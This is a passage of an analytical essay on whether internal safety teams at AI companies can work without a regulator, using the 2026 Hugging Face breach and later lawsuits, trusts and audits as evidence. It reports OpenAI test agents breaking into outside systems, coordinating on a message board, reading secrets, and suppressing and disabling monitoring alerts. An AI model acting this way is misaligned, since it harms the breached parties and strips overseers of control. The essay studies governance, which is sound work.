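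| 19–21 July | A new alert leads to an investigation | OpenAI stops the tests, discovers that its own agents were responsible and says so publicly |

### Access, reporting line or authority to stop

If the newspaper described their reply correctly, the executives overruled the two employees who had emailed them. The employees knew enough to object, and their objection reached the top of the company. But the executives who received it cared about the release date, and the employees had no power to enforce their request. No public evidence shows whether anyone forwarded the emails to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release.

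According to OpenAI, the on-call staff made the 27 June decision themselves and nobody overruled them, so a more independent team might have made the same mistake. Because the test required the models to hack, the staff may have found signs of hacking easy to dismiss.

OpenAI reports that on 5 July the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or grasp how much the agents were communicating. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. The company fixed the security faults it had found and restarted the tests two days later. Nobody seems to have hidden anything from these leaders, but the company had no procedure for bringing the facts together.

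It also seems to have been unclear who could stop a test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post accompanying the report, OpenAI admitted weaknesses in how it had escalated early warnings and promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When the most severe kind of alert comes in, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

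That rule reverses the burden of proof, much as SUBSAFE does. It might have stopped the test on 27 June if the alert had counted as severe. But OpenAI wrote the rule itself and can relax it the next time a release is late.

### How much hindsight explains

OpenAI wrote in its report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a post it published the same day, it wrote "should have", which comes close to admitting fault. The report's wording leaves open the possibility that the staff acted reasonably.

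The on-call staff can fairly say that the danger was clear only in hindsight, because security teams see many alerts and most come to nothing. That defence is weaker for the executives, because the two employees complained in advance. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Its investigation found roughly the gap that the employees had described. The employees might have prevented the breach if they'd had the authority to insist on monitoring before a test began.

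The emails may still seem more prescient now than they did when they were sent. Staff at a large company raise many concerns, and after an accident people look for the ones that proved right. It would help to know how many other warnings executives received, and how many of those were groundless. OpenAI replied to the newspaper in general terms, saying that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems, according to an automated summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

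On 20 August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The answers could show whether the two emails were unusual. But employees who expect a state prosecutor to get their names may stop putting concerns in writing.

### What OpenAI did without an order

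OpenAI's response to the breach, which no regulator ordered, is evidence against the view that internal safety independence depends on an external regulator. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the internal model that had done most of the damage. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that it also delayed its next major model, Astra. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

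For a company facing investigation, OpenAI was unusually frank in its 37-page report. Outsiders could hardly have discovered on their own that a team had seen trouble in May or that staff had let the June test continue. OpenAI also asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts and let them talk to staff, and METR called this an excellent precedent.

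OpenAI asked the outside reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). That week includes the attack but not the emails, the observation in May or the June alert. The reviewers therefore examined the models' actions, and only OpenAI described what its staff had done. The emails became public through a newspaper almost five weeks after the report.

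#### Why OpenAI responded as it did

Publicity explains the first disclosure fairly well. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server. In the model of an override, q was close to 1, so silence would have gained OpenAI a few days at most.

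The states probably didn't prompt the technical report, because by 29 July OpenAI (2026) had already promised to publish one. The letter from 15 attorneys general telling the company to preserve its records came on 4 August (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). But the letter may have affected how much the report admitted, because OpenAI then had to expect prosecutors to see the records anyway.

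The slowdown is harder to explain. OpenAI announced it about two weeks after the letter, the same week that Alabama issued its subpoena. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and both investors and business customers would want to know that it could control its models. No public evidence shows how much either group pressed for a pause.

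OpenAI says it acted out of conviction. It called the breach a "warning shot" and said the pause came at significant cost. Some of the new safeguards also responded to Astra's abilities, so OpenAI might have wanted them even without the breach. A company interested only in its reputation could probably have done less than hold back its largest training run.

OpenAI also had a selfish reason to pause. The agents had gained administrator access to part of its own research systems and read 956 stored secrets, Sabin reported. The breach harmed OpenAI itself, just as the accidents that Responsible Care seems to have reduced harmed the chemical companies. This makes the pause weaker evidence of internal independence, because by August management itself wanted the problem fixed. When employees sent their emails, the company had not yet suffered any harm, and by the newspaper's account it didn't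 act on their warning.

#### How long it lasted

Some research was slowly resuming by 26 August. An Astra model was in public use by November, so its delay lasted at most about three months. In August, OpenAI set no date for restarting its largest run.

OpenAI continued to disclose problems after the pause began to ease. In early October it reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to California's account in Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This is worrying because OpenAI's new stopping rule depends on alerts.

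In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during testing, Sabin reported. An OpenAI spokesperson later said every major AI lab had identified the problem. Once OpenAI had admitted the largest incident, each further admission was less embarrassing. Companies may also have searched their records harder, as Genentech did after the inspectors visited. If so, their ordinary checks had missed the incidents, and the companies found them only because an outside event prompted them to look.

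### Investigations and lawsuits

As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have fined OpenAI over the breach, and no court is known to have ruled on it. California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued OpenAI on 16 November.

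In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. According to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas with mostly published material and a few dozen redacted messages.

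These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the suit's account. Its spokesperson said the suit singled the company out and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI has published a great deal about the incident it chose to explain, but California wants to decide which incidents to examine. The EU's AI Office had the same complaint.

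California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If each of 80 incidents counted once against both OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000, or 0.2% of the $200 million gain in the model of an override. A court might instead count violations by the number of people misled, for example, and reach a far larger sum. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state calls risky and to change how it works. A court order about testing could matter more to a safety team than the money, because management couldn't drop it when a competitor released something.

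The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, and is based in part on the claim that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. Alabama's subpoena rests on a consumer protection law alone. Such laws give voluntary commitments legal weight after the fact. They also give companies a reason to promise less, since a developer that had never claimed to monitor its tests closely would be harder to accuse of deception.

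Delaware may have more influence over OpenAI than most states. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that the state's justice department approved the company's restructuring in 2025 and has now served it with a subpoena. Duball mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI and other developers.

A public-interest law group sued OpenAI separately on 29 September, arguing that the company is responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group claims that OpenAI knew the agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI has said that some of its staff knew agents were misbehaving, but that the leaders handling the July response didn't know the full extent. If a court decides that a company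 knows whatever its employees have put in writing, ignoring a written warning will become more expensive, and executives will have a stronger reason to act on one.

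## What could stand in for a regulator

Besides courts, other outsiders could impose serious consequences on a company that ignores its safety team. Trustees can dismiss directors, reviewers can publish unfavorable findings, insurers can refuse cover and engineers can resign. If some mixture of these works reliably, the dependence thesis is wrong that a regulator is needed, and AI companies could protect their safety staff without waiting for a legislature to act.

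### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose. Anthropic thought this was not enough, because this legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. So it gave a special class of shares to a trust designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the business. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November share listing, the trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors (four of seven).

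Removing directors is a sanction, and potentially a severe one, since directors can dismiss a chief executive. Anthropic's safety policy also gives the trust a small share of the other two powers. The trust can demand outside reviews, and Anthropic needs its approval if the main reason for going ahead with a risky model is that competitors would do the same. But the prospectus gives the trust no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said he hadn't seen an explicit rule that lets the board decide whether to release a dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

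Under the structure for the listing, Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the general votes, which normally lets them choose three directors. The trust chooses the other four, but it doesn't fully control the seat of one "designated" director. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the question to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. The trust can therefore count on three seats, as many as the founders, and employees may decide the fourth. At OpenAI in 2023, employees took the chief executive's side within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic's founders and employees together can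 overrule the trust.

In October 2026 the trust's appointees were not a majority of the board. One of the trust's four directors had resigned in May, and the trust had not yet chosen a replacement, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three trust appointees among six directors, with the chief executive breaking ties.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that Cuéllar went easy on the company, but the remaining trustees now know that a trustee can move to a senior job there, which gives them a reason not to annoy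 the company. The risk directors at HBOS had a similar reason not to annoy their colleagues.

The trust is not publicly known to have removed a director or stopped a release. It may have influence that outsiders can't see, because it appointed both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. But Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported that the terms governing the trust were still secret in October, so outsiders couldn't tell how easily someone might dissolve it.

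### The state agreements with OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit parent is a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf. When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation in 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. This gave the two attorneys general something close to a licensing power for a few months, and they used it to secure conditions from OpenAI.

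Stokel-Walker describes the main terms of California's agreement with OpenAI. The nonprofit can appoint and remove every director of the business. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Delaware added the condition that the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. OpenAI must also warn Delaware before making major changes to its governance.

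These protections are stronger than a company policy because OpenAI can't rewrite them alone. If management abolished the committee, either attorney general could go to court. They could probably do much less about a committee that kept its powers but never used them, since the agreements don't specify when the committee should stop a model. The committee could have required better monitoring of the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, but only if somebody had told it the monitoring was missing.

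Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business and may be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, the committee's chairman, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, are the two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano joined in September 2026 and can observe the business board's meetings but not vote.

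The attorneys general gave up most of their leverage when they let the restructuring go ahead. A nuclear regulator can add conditions to a licence after discovering a problem, whereas these officials would have to persuade a court that OpenAI had broken the agreement or a law. They also have no such agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, none of which is a charity's subsidiary.

### Directors who don't ask

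Shareholders can sue directors who fail to watch for serious dangers. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting such problems to them. Plaintiffs rarely won these cases, and the best-known exception is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products containing listeria, and three people died. Managers had seen positive tests for years, but the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety. Blue Bell argued that it had followed government rules and passed inspections. Delaware's Supreme Court held that this did not excuse the board from monitoring the company's most important risk, and let the case proceed.

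In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar case against Boeing's directors to proceed, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety before the 737 MAX crashes. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

This duty acts as a sanction, and it mostly supports the safety function's reporting line. A head of safety can tell directors that they could be sued if they never ask about catastrophic risk. The duty is much less help when directors hear out the head of safety and then overrule them, because courts rarely second-guess directors' good-faith decisions.

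Corporate law also depends on regulation, because courts have been readiest to apply directors' duty of oversight where a company broke the law. In 2009 a Delaware judge refused to apply it to Citigroup's mortgage losses, treating them as ordinary business risk. AI companies are subject to few safety laws compared with food and aircraft makers, although California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act have added some. Corporate law may therefore work better as a supplement to a regulator than as a replacement.

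The listing did make one kind of lawsuit easier to bring at Anthropic. Under Delaware law, shareholders who own at least 2% of a public benefit corporation can sue to enforce its duty to balance profit against its public purpose. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing, 2% would have cost $30 billion. But the law protects directors who made an informed and disinterested choice, and people who own no shares still can't sue to enforce the duty.

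### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The research group METR has gone further than any other outsider in checking a frontier developer's claims. It sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. One of Anthropic's safety thresholds covers this speedup.

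METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

METR also compared two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In May, METR (2026) had found that the section on automated research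 in Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, so the dispute was about candour and a threshold. METR still found a difference that no one else outside the company could have seen. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, and the assessment may have contributed to that decision.

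This closely resembles an inspection, with one large gap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, while METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason, because a careless rival would want a method for speeding up AI research. But readers have to take METR's main conclusion largely on trust. The EU's AI Office could demand the same evidence and keep it confidential, and Anthropic could not decide what the office's experts were allowed to see.

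In 2025 METR thought its review methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game them. Anthropic seems to have cooperated, so the November assessment doesn't show how the methods would work at an uncooperative company.

### Who chooses the auditor

METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse the data. It therefore avoids the main fault of the auditors in Gujarat, who were paid by the factories they audited. But METR still needs developers to invite it. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and any of them could decline next time. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, four developers gave METR access to their internal models for its first joint report on the risks from AI agents inside AI companies, and each could approve what non-public evidence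 appeared.

Several proposals would make such reviews routine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of assurance, from a short audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. METR's work at Anthropic falls in between. The higher levels require deep access to a company's staff and computers, and a company with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer for them.

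*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Private regulators could probably recruit experts faster than a ministry. But companies would look for the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to check results and withdraw licences from those that allowed too much. It would still need a competent public body, though a smaller one than if it regulated the companies directly.

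A company could also take the choice of auditor away from its own managers. Anthropic has partly done this by letting its trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. OpenAI's safety committee could do the same. The White House accord doesn't stop managers from picking the auditors they must hire by 31 December.

None of these reviewers can stop a release, though a head of safety could cite their findings.

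### Lawsuits, insurers and investors

Liability raises L, the loss in the model of an override. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to listen to the people who predict that harm. Unlike a regulator, a court doesn't need to know in advance which safeguards work.

The main weakness is delay. In the example, management faces a 60% chance of exposure and a $500 million loss, so the override costs $310 million once internal costs are included. If a trial takes six years and managers count a loss that distant at half its value, the cost falls to $160 million. That is less than the $200 million gain, so they go ahead. Some managers will have changed jobs by then and may not count the loss at all.

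Liability also works worst for the largest harms, since a bankrupt company can't pay and the victims of a catastrophe may not survive to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a smaller accident showed that a company had risked a much larger one, courts could add punitive damages for the larger risk. The Hugging Face breach looks like the kind of case this proposal is meant to cover, but a judge would have to estimate the probability of a kind of disaster that has never happened.

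Insurers could make a company pay for its risks before anything goes wrong, by charging premiums. They have sometimes acted much like inspectors. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company sent engineers to examine boilers and insured those that passed. It could learn from many past explosions, but insurers have no comparable record for frontier AI. In late 2025, several American insurers asked state officials for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. An insurer's refusal to cover a developer would work like a refused licence only if the law required AI companies to carry insurance, as American law does for nuclear plants. Without that requirement, the developer could operate uninsured.

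Investors get information earlier. A listed company has to disclose important risks, and Anthropic's admission about its research threshold appeared in its prospectus. This resembles an inspection that the company carries out on itself. The prospectus states on its cover that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. The SEC can punish a company afterwards for misleading investors. Boeing paid $200 million for misleading them about the 737 MAX, but only in September 2022, almost four years after the plane's first crash.

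Securities law punishes a company for deceiving shareholders, not for overruling its safety team. Anthropic could tell investors that it might release a dangerous model under competitive pressure, and that disclosure would protect it from a claim that it had hidden the risk. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as playing down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The SEC is itself a public regulator, so even a perfect disclosure rule would be poor evidence that companies can do without a regulator.

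### Resigning and speaking out

Staff can put pressure on a company faster than any court can, by resigning and criticizing it publicly. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported a surge of public attention to AI risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

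A public resignation raises both the chance of exposure and the internal cost of an override, so it acts partly like an inspection and partly like a sanction. But a person can resign only once, and neither departure is known to have stopped a particular release. In the example without a regulator, resignations would have to cost the company more than $150 million, instead of $10 million, before management backed down. The threat to resign by almost all of OpenAI's staff in 2023 easily exceeded that amount, but a safety team is much smaller, and the company can replace its members with people who worry less.

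Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists revealed it.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Their presence helps a company to recruit and reassures the public, whether or not managers take their advice. If they left, they could speak freely or work for bodies that are short of experts, including the EU's AI Office. The usual reply is that they would lose access to information and leave decisions to less cautious colleagues. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed. Hubinger's personal estimate of the risk of extinction within a decade was more than 10%, but Hubinger judged the risk from current models to be low.

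Which side is right depends on whether objections inside a company change anything, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI executives reportedly disregarded two employees who warned them about monitoring, but Kolter's committee did delay a release. Leaving has also had unexpected results, since Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns and then built one of its strongest competitors. Safety staff would probably do more good by agreeing in advance which decision would make them all resign and telling the board, because managers can still respond to a threat before it is carried out.

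### An inspectorate run by rivals

AI companies could also inspect one another, as nuclear operators do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The Frontier Model Forum, a trade body for frontier developers, shares safety research but doesn't inspect or grade its members. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results, so some cooperation between rivals is possible.

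Testing a public model is much easier than opening a laboratory to a competitor. Most nuclear utilities sold electricity in separate regions, so they had little to lose from showing an engineer from another company how they ran a plant. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it might help other developers, so it would be very unlikely to let an OpenAI engineer on loan to an inspection team spend two weeks reading that evidence.

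An AI inspectorate would therefore need permanent staff who could not soon join a competitor, and would need to keep its findings from the member companies. It could still read out a grade at a closed meeting of chief executives. Security might be the best place to start, because companies lose little by teaching one another how to stop agents from escaping, and three of them have admitted such break-ins.

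It is harder to make a company act on a bad grade. Peach Bottom stayed open for fifteen months after receiving the lowest grade, until the NRC shut it down. An AI company with a bad grade and a popular new model would have even more reason to ignore its peers. Because they would gain if it waited, it could accuse them of self-interest, sometimes correctly. Competition law could also make the companies nervous about agreeing to hold back a product.

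### Putting the substitutes together

The arrangement closest to a regulator would combine OpenAI's safety committee with Anthropic's outside reviewers. The committee would choose the reviewers and give them permanent access, and the reviewers could publish their conclusions without the managers' consent. Employees could report to the committee directly, with legal protection. State officials would hold the company to the agreement, and lawsuits would punish it for harm it caused. No company has all of this, though OpenAI has the stronger power to halt a release and Anthropic has gone further in opening its research to outsiders.

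| Power | Best substitute | Where it gives way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection | Reviewers chosen by the committee, and protected staff | The company can limit their access or stop inviting them |
| Licensing | A committee that can halt releases, backed by a state agreement | It binds one company and depends on its members' nerve |
| Sanction | Liability, with insurance where the law requires it | The penalty arrives late and can't exceed what the company owns |

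Such a combination could protect a safety team fairly well if the company wanted it to. Overrides would be more likely to come to light, and managers would know that several people outside their control could object. Much of it would still depend on government, because attorneys general enforce the agreement, courts award the damages and legislatures protect the employees.

No substitute for a regulator can license the whole industry. OpenAI's committee can withhold permission only from OpenAI, and Anthropic's trust has influence only over Anthropic. If both stopped a dangerous release, xAI or Meta could still go ahead with a similar one. Anthropic cited this possibility as its reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause, and neither company can prevent it by improving its own governance.
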